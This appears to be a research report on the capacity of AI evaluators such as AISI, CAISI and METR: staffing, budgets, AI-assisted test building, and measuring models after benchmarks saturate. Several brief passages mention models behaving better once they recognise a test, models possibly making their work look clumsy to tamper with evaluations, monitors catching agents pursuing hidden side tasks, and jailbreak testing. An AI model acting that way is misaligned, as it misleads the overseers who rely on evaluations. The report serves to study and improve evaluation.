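| May 2026 | Employees | Roughly 100 |
| October 2026 | Technical experts | More than 100 |

The first figure and the one for May 2024 come from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), in which its chair, Ian Hogarth, recalls finding one AI researcher in the department when he arrived. An earlier update by Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, gives the count of 23 and a goal of 50 to 60 by the end of that year. Only a ratio is available for October 2023, when, the trade body techUK (2024) notes, the institute reported tripling its research capacity. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), describes a growing team but gives no number.

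The two staff figures for the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2026 may be compatible. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star, put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees. Five months later, the AI minister said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that it had over a hundred technical experts. That figure doesn't cover everyone, since the institute's website lists "100+ technical staff" separately from its policy, operations and strategy teams. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) puts the ratio of technical to support staff at organisations like AISI and METR at six to ten to one. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would mean a total of about 110 to 117, which a journalist could reasonably round to 100.

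From February 2024 to October 2026, AISI's technical staff therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. "More than 100" is vague, but even 150 staff would mean the team only doubled each year. Growth has probably slowed. If AISI met its goal for 2024, its technical staff more than doubled that year and has grown by about 50% a year since.

AISI's growth doesn't show how fast the whole field is growing, because METR, Apollo Research, the EU AI Office (which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act) and developers' own teams may be growing at quite different rates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR is "investing heavily in hiring", but doesn't give a headcount.

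### AISI's budget

AISI's budget was due to fall and then stay flat. In October 2025, its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £66 million for that financial year and £60 million for each of the next four. According to a footnote, this would "maintain current operations". Since pay usually rises, a flat budget would probably have supported fewer people each year.

The government changed course a year later, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI on 24 October, without specifying how many years it would cover. If AISI gets the money in equal parts over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year, two-thirds more than planned. IFP estimates that a technical post costs $350,000 a year in total, so the extra £40 million a year could pay for about 150 more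 people. If AISI instead spent the whole sum in one year, its budget for that year would be three times what was planned, with nothing extra afterwards.

### The US centre

Congress allocated the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to an April letter to the House Appropriations Committee from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations. AISI's planned £60 million a year, or about $80 million, is eight times as much. The New York Times article compares CAISI's $10 million with £360 million for AISI, but the British figure must cover several years, so the annual figure is a fairer comparison.

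The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, is seeking $28 million for CAISI in 2027, about two and a half times its current budget of $11 million (Gates and Szakal 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The real increase would be smaller because CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. IFP counts half of that loan and puts the 2026 total at $15 million, so $28 million would be just under double.

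That was still only a request in June 2026. It would also cut funding for NIST's laboratories by about 14%, as would the version then before the House, so CAISI would have to expand inside a shrinking agency. FedScoop reported in July that Representative Jay Obernolte had proposed an amendment to give CAISI $100 million, more than the request. He withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, though the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported it.

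IFP estimated what CAISI needs by costing the tasks that the government's AI Action Plan gives it. By its estimate, a minimal centre that could run basic tests for weapons and hacking risks on new models would cost $26 million a year, and one that could do everything in the plan would cost $84 million. IFP spoke to people at evaluation organisations and compared its proposed staffing levels with those at AISI, but it also campaigns for more funding and signed the April letter.

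IFP's estimate is probably too low because it assumes that tests will "run for many years before needing major updates", which would let CAISI hire engineers to build a first wave and later move them to running it. This may be true of a test for a fixed threshold, but not of suites that track the best models, as the short useful lives of Cybench and METR's enlarged suite show. CAISI would have to keep most of those engineers building new tests. IFP's budget has $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running tests, whereas Apollo Research estimated that running tests takes only about a tenth of the total effort.

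### Staff growth against the growth in work

The rates below cover different periods, and some come from only two data points.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| AISI's technical staff, February 2024 to October 2026 | About 1.7 times |
| AISI's budget as planned in 2025 | A 9% cut, then none |
| CAISI's regular budget, if Congress grants the request | 2.5 times, for one year |
| Length of hacking tasks models can do, doubling every 8 months | 2.8 times |
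| Length of hacking tasks models can do, doubling every 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Human baseline hours, if time horizons double every 3.6 months | 10 times |

The eight-month figure comes from a UK government press release of December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI has since estimated 4.7 months. The government had set AISI's flat budget less than two months before the press release.

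AISI's staff is growing much more slowly than baseline hours, which grow tenfold a year. Staff growth would keep up only if time horizons took about 16 months to double, more than twice METR's original estimate.

Evaluators can collect ten times as many baseline hours without hiring ten times as many employees, because contractors do most of this work and evaluators can estimate some completion times instead of measuring them. Costs also start low enough that a well-funded evaluator could keep up for a year or two, even with a budget growing far more slowly than the work. At an assumed $100 an hour, three attempts at each of ten 160-hour tasks would cost $480,000. A year later, the same exercise on longer tasks would cost $4.8 million, which AISI could afford. It would cost $48 million after two years, more than half of AISI's planned budget, and $480 million after three.

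However, money may not be enough to buy skilled people's time. METR's *Progress Report* describes a follow-up to its trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Skilled people may be just as reluctant to spend weeks working without AI to set a human baseline.

The number of models to test is a much smaller problem. By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models in about two years, or around 15 a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together now release about 19 a year. Suppose AISI tested all of them in four risk areas, and each area took a team of four people two weeks per model, the upper end of METR's estimate for its own suite. That comes to 152 team-weeks a year, or the work of about 14 people. AISI has enough technical staff for that, if developers give it access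 in time. It published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model.

Testing safeguards may take more labour per model than it used to. According to the December press release, the time AISI's specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Those hours still add little to the total labour so far.

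### Why headcount is a weak measure

Only some of AISI's hundred technical staff build or run dangerous capability evaluations. In 2024, Hogarth described testing in five areas: chemical and biological misuse, hacking, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards. AISI's website now gives seven examples of its research areas, including alignment, control (how to oversee a model that may be misaligned) and making society more resilient to AI. AISI has at least eight areas, because the list omits chemical and biological risks, which it still tests for.

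If AISI divided its technical staff equally among its areas, each would have had four or five people in February 2024 and about 12 now. Staff per area would have grown 2.7 times, while the whole team grew more than four times. Only about half of the eight areas mainly concern what models can do, so perhaps 50 people work on questions like those in this report's tables. The real division is surely uneven, but this estimate shows that total headcount can easily overstate capacity.

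AISI's staff also do a lot besides research. Beaumont's review of 2025 lists crisis exercises for government departments, public software tools and grants to outside researchers. METR's work is similarly divided. Its *Progress Report* covers automated monitoring of AI agents and plans to study how models are likely to behave, as well as what they can do.

In its early months, AISI's main performance measure was the total number of years its team had spent working on frontier AI, which rose from 150 in November 2023 to 168 in January 2024. This measure counts one veteran as much as several new graduates, which is sensible for work that depends on judgement. It also shows losses of experience that a headcount can hide. AISI now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director, and replacing them with two junior engineers would leave its stated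 headcount of "more than 100" unchanged.

Neither measure shows whether a team has the right specialists. A machine-learning engineer can't write questions that would challenge a virologist, and few people know how to exploit a modern web browser. The October budget also includes £165 million for a national biosecurity initiative with its own laboratory, and this initiative may compete with AISI for biologists.

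New staff may also have to wait before they can work on the most sensitive tests. AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, and not every job requires vetting. But the two lower levels of British security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. An expert who moves from San Francisco to London might therefore wait years to see classified information about weapons, though they could start work on public hacking puzzles within months.

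### What evaluators are short of

Evaluators and their supporters don't all describe the same shortage, and METR has named talent as a bigger obstacle than money. AISI can pay most staff up to £145,000 a year, and the New York Times article reports that many gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies to work there. Developers' ability to outbid the government is growing. The same article says that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023, or roughly fivefold growth a year. Companies often pay researchers partly in shares, although a valuation isn't a staff budget.

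A larger budget helps AISI only if it can use the money to hire people. Even if all 100 technical staff earned £145,000, their pay would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of its budget. The limit on individual salaries probably hinders hiring the most sought-after researchers more than the size of the budget does.

CAISI is more clearly short of money. At IFP's cost per technical post, its whole $15 million would fund 43 posts and leave nothing for computing or support staff. Even so, Smith (2026) reported in March that CAISI was inviting AI experts to express interest in joining. Pay is a problem there too, because IFP budgets for salaries of about $195,000, the top of the normal federal scale, but thinks CAISI would need to pay senior researchers more.

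Computing power seems to be less of a constraint for government evaluators. AISI has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, and it promises recruits "ample compute". IFP's $84 million plan for CAISI includes only about $6 million for computing power. But evaluators can't run a closed model on their own computers, so they still depend on the developer for access and high enough request limits.

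Hiring more staff doesn't remove AISI's dependence on AI companies for access to their models. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, but it can't require companies to hand over a model. Its researchers also don't learn how companies train their best models. AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. A team twice the size could build more tests between releases, but it wouldn't get more time with each model.

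## Whether software tools and AI can speed up test building

Evaluators who can't hire fast enough can try to build more tests with the staff they have, for example by sharing supporting software so that each team doesn't have to write its own. AISI released Inspect, its framework for building and running evaluations, as free software in May 2024. A team supplies the tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a scoring rule. Inspect provides connections to the main developers' models, isolated environments where agents can run commands, and a viewer for reading what the agents did.

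If 20 teams each have one test to run on models from five companies, and each team writes its own software, they need 100 connections between tests and models. With a shared framework they need 25, one for each test and one for each company. When a company changes how its models accept requests, one repair to the framework fixes the problem for every team.

Outside contributors also add finished tests to a public library called Inspect Evals, which includes Cybench and SWE-bench. This lets a new institute start testing almost immediately, but having more tests available doesn't mean they are hard enough to measure further gains in capability. For example, making Cybench easier to run doesn't make its tasks harder for Claude Mythos Preview.

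Standard software can also make models look weaker if it suits them badly, as Zhang and colleagues found with Cybench. METR, however, found no significant difference when it compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding tools.

Evaluators can reuse tasks as well as software. To test whether one model could catch another doing something it shouldn't, METR added a second task for agents to pursue alongside existing HCAST tasks, then asked a monitoring model to spot the agents that were doing both. METR had to write the second tasks, but it already had working environments for the first ones. HCAST tasks can be useful for this even if they are far too easy to measure the best models' abilities.

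### Tests that AI generates

Anthropic has released two tools, Petri and Bloom, that automate much more of the work. With Petri, a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an employee asking an AI assistant to hide a safety problem. An "auditor" model then writes the employee's messages over many turns and generates the company's emails and files. A second model scores the transcript for traits such as deception.

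Bloom starts from a behaviour instead of a situation, so a researcher might ask it to measure how often a model flatters users. Bloom then defines what would count as flattery, generates scenarios that could provoke it, runs them and scores the results. Anthropic said it built test suites for four behaviours this way in a few days, whereas most of the dangerous capability tests in this report took months.

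This speed carries over only partly to tests of dangerous capabilities. Petri and Bloom measure how often a model does something it can already do, so their scenarios don't have to be difficult. A capability test needs tasks that challenge the model and have verifiable answers.

Simulated environments can also produce wrong test results. An auditor model that simulates a web server has to predict how a real server would respond to an attack. It might report a successful break-in when a real server would have blocked the attack, or miss an attack that would have worked. Hacking tests therefore need real software. In biology, a model that scores a laboratory protocol has to determine whether the protocol would work, which even specialists sometimes dispute.

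The tools are more useful for testing safeguards. Evaluators need many varied requests to test whether a model refuses to help with a weapon, and AI can write those quickly. Evaluators can also use generated conversations to look for prompts that draw out more of a model's ability.

Even in tests of behaviour, generating scenarios is easier than making them convincing. METR calls sampling models' behaviour with tools like Petri "the simpler part" of its planned work on how models are likely to act. Models usually know when someone is testing them and behave better as a result, so generating scenarios faster helps little if the model recognises them all as tests. METR has considered building highly realistic simulations but doesn't know whether that is feasible.

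### How much faster AI makes the work

Tom Adamczewski, MirrorCode's main engineer, guessed that AI made the work about twice as fast. Adamczewski knows the work well but had no comparable project without AI to check the guess against. Such a check matters because AI tools don't always save time. METR's earlier trials found that they slowed experienced software developers down in early 2025.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides better evidence, though about a different kind of work. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them all to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model. Each person had eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast.

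Random assignment makes this result more reliable than a guess, and making scripts run faster resembles some of the engineering behind a test suite. But the pilot only compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helped compared with working without AI. It also counted only active human time, so if a participant spent an hour at lunch while the model worked, that hour lengthened the project but wasn't counted. And speeding up a script is unusually easy to check, because anyone can time it.

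Test designs are much harder to check. Kinniment and colleagues had models design evaluations for their November update. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful but rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", Newsroom America reported.

These two findings can both be true. METR's grade describes the general standard of a model's work, but each design's usefulness has to be judged separately. A competent idea may be one that METR has already tried, or one that would take too long to build. Models can therefore be getting better at design, as the grades suggest, without yet saving METR's researchers much thought.

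The next models could change this quickly, but finding occasional good ideas still takes time. If a researcher needs half an hour to read each design and one in 20 is useful, finding a useful one takes about ten hours. That is slower than working without the model for a researcher who could think of a good test in a working day. If one in four is useful, finding one takes about two hours, which would save that researcher most of the day.

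The experiment also covers only design, the first step of building a test. The contributor who wrote a 20-hour task for METR spent most of the effort on formatting and testing it, which is closer to ordinary programming than design is. AI could therefore save more time on these later steps than on design, even if its designs remain mediocre.

### Learning from tests that models have saturated

Evaluators could put off building a new test if they could learn more from an old one. Two models that solve the same task get the same score, even if one went straight to the answer and the other tried six wrong approaches first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), an October study by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and several other institutions, tested whether such differences predict how well models would do on harder tasks.

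The researchers simulated saturation with tests whose harder tasks were still unsolved. They grouped models by half-year of release and used the seven or eight models from one half-year to predict the abilities of eight from the next. They counted a task as saturated if the three best models in the earlier group had all solved it. They gave the prediction methods only correct solutions to these easy tasks, then checked the predictions against the new models' results on the remaining tasks.

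The main experiment had 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, and covered science, mathematics, coding and hacking. Cybench supplied some of the hacking tasks. The researchers measured ability with item response theory, a method that estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability

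p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

They compared four ways of predicting θ from the transcripts:

| Method | What it uses | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | The average ability of the earlier models | 1.37 |
| Text embeddings | A numerical summary of each transcript | 1.01 |
| Absolute scoring | An AI judge's mark for one transcript at a time | 1.01 |
| Simple features | Length, writing style and similar properties | 0.86 |
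| Pairwise judging | An AI judge's comparison of two transcripts | 0.26 |

In pairwise judging, the judge compares transcripts from two models and assesses which model is more capable. Comparisons with earlier models of known ability are then used to estimate the new model's ability. This was the only method that did significantly better than scores alone across all four fields.

The 5.3-fold improvement that the researchers report is in squared error. The typical error fell 2.3-fold, from about 1.17 units using scores alone to 0.51 using pairwise judging, which is a worthwhile gain but smaller than the headline figure implies. If a model would really solve a task half the time, an overestimate of typical size would put its chances at 76% using scores alone and 62% using pairwise judging.

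The comparison also favors pairwise judging. Every new model had solved all the saturated tasks, so the models couldn't be ranked by score. For the scores-only method, the researchers therefore assumed that each new model was as good as the average model of the previous half-year, which is nearly the same as forecasting no progress. Evaluators without transcripts would do better to extend the recent trend. The study would be more convincing if pairwise judging had beaten a trend-based forecast.

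Pairwise judging worked best in coding, where it cut the error from 2.14 to 0.14, and in hacking, where the error fell from 1.39 to 0.26. Its advantage in science and mathematics was not statistically significant. The coding and hacking results are encouraging for evaluators of hacking and AI research, whose tests saturate quickly. The science questions don't involve laboratory work, so the study is less useful to evaluators of biological risk.

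Developers would have to share their models' reasoning and records of the tools the models used. In hacking, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.75 when the researchers removed the reasoning, and to 0.79 when they removed the tool records. Coding estimates depended on the reasoning but not on the tool records. Most companies hide their models' full reasoning from outsiders. Even with the reasoning hidden, the method beat the scores-only estimate for all six closed models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but they tried those models only on coding.

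### Why the failure in early 2025 matters

When the researchers repeated the experiment for earlier periods, pairwise judging failed to beat the scores-only estimate in four of ten science and mathematics cases. Its worst failure was in early 2025, with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

In mathematics, the mean squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models released in that period and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The method underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. By the formula above, it would have predicted a 5% to 11% chance of success on a task that a reasoning model would actually solve half the time.

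Long transcripts may have made the reasoning models look less sure of themselves, but that can't fully explain the error, because removing the reasoning reduced it only to 3.37. The judge had learned from older models how a model's writing relates to its capability, and that relationship had changed.

This failure is more serious than a similar error in an ordinary half-year because it happened when a new kind of model broke the trend, which is when evaluators most need a measurement. While progress is steady, they can make a reasonable estimate by extending the trend, without much need for transcripts. The error was also in the dangerous direction, since an evaluator using the method to rule out a capability would have been reassured about the models that had improved most.

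The failure seems more likely to have come from the change in how the models worked than from distance alone, because pairwise judging was about as accurate for models far above the earlier group as for models close to it. Evaluators can't know in advance when the next such change will come. The good results for pairwise judging in coding and hacking cover only late 2025 and early 2026, after reasoning models had become common, so nobody has tested it across a similar change in those fields.

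The method also gets less reliable if evaluators keep using it instead of building new tests. The first time, they compare the new model with older ones whose abilities they have measured on hard tasks. If they then compare the next model with the first new model, they are relying on an estimate of that model's abilities, and any error carries forward. Models might also learn to make their work look clumsy. METR has begun to study how well models can reason about tampering with evaluations in this way.

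Evaluators could reduce these risks by keeping even ten unsolved tasks alongside the old suite. If they predict from the transcripts that a model will fail nearly all ten and it solves six, they know the method no longer works. Ten tasks are much quicker to build than a hundred, so transcripts could help a team during the months before its next suite is ready.

### Replacing human baselines

Human baselines are the hardest part of a long test to speed up with AI. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million.

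When METR has no reliable record of how long a task took contractors, it uses an expert's guess or the time it took someone who was testing the task for faults. But a tester may know things about the task that a newcomer wouldn't.

Thomas Kwa of METR has described another option, using an AI model to estimate task difficulty. Evaluators would first ask the model how long people need for tasks that people have already done. If its estimates were consistently 30% too short, the evaluators would correct for that when using it on new tasks. The model could process an entire suite in an afternoon.

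METR's January suite has no measured human time above 18.5 hours. A judge that accurately estimates how long people take on tasks of 2 to 18 hours might be badly wrong about tasks of 160 hours, and evaluators couldn't tell without measured times. They could check by timing people on a random sample of the longer tasks. For the 50 tasks of 32 hours, timing two attempts at each of five tasks would take 320 hours, compared with 3,200 for all 50. Five tasks would be enough to reveal a large error but not a small one.

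*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* describes an experiment that looked beyond time and used GPT-5.4 to score METR's tasks on about 25 factors that might make them difficult. The aim was to test whether models are unusually strong at certain kinds of task. The results supported this idea less than the author expected, but the author still believes it. The author concedes that the scoring framework may have been flawed and would be hard to fix without bias after seeing the results. AI can produce thousands of such ratings cheaply, but evaluators have to decide what counts as a good rating before they look at the scores.

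Evaluators could also estimate a task's difficulty from which models solve it instead of how long humans take, as Fithian did with item response theory. This would help with tasks where human time is a poor guide to difficulty. But if every model fails a task, evaluators can tell that it is hard but not how hard, so they can't use this method to measure how much headroom a new suite has.

### Letting people use AI

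*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* proposes measuring a task by the combined cost of the human and AI labour needed to complete it, rather than continuing to ask people to work without AI. If an engineer earning $100 an hour finished a task in 20 hours with $500 of AI use, the task's cost would be $2,500.

This would let engineers keep their usual tools, which should make them easier to recruit. Cost also works as a measure for projects that several people share, and it reflects the difference between an expert's hour and a beginner's.

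The main drawback is that the measure changes as AI improves. If a year later the same engineer needs only five hours and $200 of AI use, the cost of the same task falls to $700. The proposed solution is to keep separate sets of tasks for different periods, such as one from the second quarter of 2026 and another from early 2027. Evaluators could then compare tasks within a set, but they would lose the simple long-term trend that makes time horizons useful for forecasts.

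Price can also be a poor measure of difficulty. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test used real freelance programming jobs, and the fees clients had paid had little to do with how hard the jobs were for AI. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* therefore recommends recording several properties of each task, including how long it takes in practice and how much guidance a person has to give the AI. That would describe tasks better, but a forecast based on eight properties is harder to understand than one based on hours.

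METR's experiment with the fine-tuning script offers another way to avoid conventional baselines. Everyone used AI, so nobody had to give it up, and each participant needed eight hours however capable the model was. Testing with twenty people would take 160 hours per model, whether this year or next, whereas conventional baseline hours grow about tenfold a year at the current doubling time. There is a limit to how fast the script can get, so this task has a ceiling too. The experiment also measures how much a model helps a researcher, which matters for AI research but doesn't show whether the model could do the work alone.

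Kwa expects many of the new measures not to use human hours. METR might then be able to say that AI makes researchers ten times as productive without knowing whether the AI's time horizon exceeds 200 hours. A safety policy with a threshold based on research speed could use that result, but one based on time horizons would have to change.

### What tools can and can't shorten

The table sorts the main steps by how far software and AI have changed them.

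| Step | Effect of tools | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to models and running tasks | Already shorter | Faulty tasks, restarts, access |
| Writing varied prompts for safeguard tests | Already shorter | Checking that the scenarios are realistic |
| Finding suspicious runs | Already shorter | Human decisions about flagged runs |
| Programming environments and scoring | Probably shorter, by an uncertain amount | Finding errors and shortcuts |
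| Estimating how hard tasks are | Could become much shorter | Timing people on a sample |
| Measuring models after saturation | Could become much shorter | Hard tasks to catch failures |
| Choosing what to test | Little so far | Expert judgement |
| Timing people without AI | Hardly any | Recruitment and the length of the task |
| Laboratory trials | Hardly any | Approvals, training, growing cells |

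AI therefore helps most with hacking and software tests, where programs can run the tasks and check the answers. It helps least with practical biology tests, where it could draft a trial's paperwork but not shorten the laboratory work.

Validation could also become a larger share of the work. If AI writes 500 tasks in a week and a specialist can check ten a day, checking them takes ten working weeks. Another model could do the first check. But models may make the same mistakes, and the model under test might have helped write the tasks, so evaluators would still want people to inspect a sample.

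### Faster tests and faster models

AI also speeds up the development of the models that evaluators must test. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI alone makes the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The 1.7 figure is how fast finished models improve, after all the delays in developing them, while Adamczewski's similar, twofold guess is how much AI speeds up building tests. That guess is one engineer's impression, and a suite that depends on virologists or human baselines would gain less from AI than MirrorCode did.

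Suppose a six-month build consists of three months of engineering and three months of waiting for people. The best model starts with a time horizon of 5 hours, the suite can measure horizons of up to 160 hours, and horizons double every 3.6 months. AI then makes the engineering twice as fast, and progress becomes 1.7 times as fast as it is now.

| Case | Build time | Time until models reach the ceiling | Useful life |
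|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| Faster engineering only | 4.5 months | 18 months | 13.5 months |
| Faster engineering and faster progress | 4.5 months | 10.6 months | 6.1 months |
| Instant engineering and faster progress | 3 months | 10.6 months | 7.6 months |

Even if engineering took no time, it wouldn't make up for the faster progress. To get a year of use from the 4.5-month build, the team would have to raise the ceiling to about 1,100 hours, or almost seven months of full-time work per task. People couldn't complete those tasks within the build time, so the team would need a good substitute for human baselines. That substitute could help more than another doubling of programming speed.

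AI can speed up test building more when the test is nearly all software, as in hacking. If engineering takes 90% of a six-month build and AI makes it ten times as fast, the build takes a little over a month. Evaluators also don't need the huge training runs that slow down developers, so AI could in principle speed up the building of hacking tests more than it speeds up model development.

Developers, though, can use a new model internally before anyone outside has access, while independent evaluators usually have to wait for its release or for limited early access. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks. At least two built on existing work: the model-training contest that METR had also used with Mythos 5.1, and a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Ten days is enough to use such material but leaves little time to build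 new tests with the new model's help.

Lifland and colleagues now expect that at some point in 2027, companies will have AI researchers so good that they would rather lose their entire human research staff than stop using the AIs. An AI that capable could presumably also design good evaluations. But evaluators would need to test it before they could trust its evaluations, and they would have to build those first tests with weaker models.
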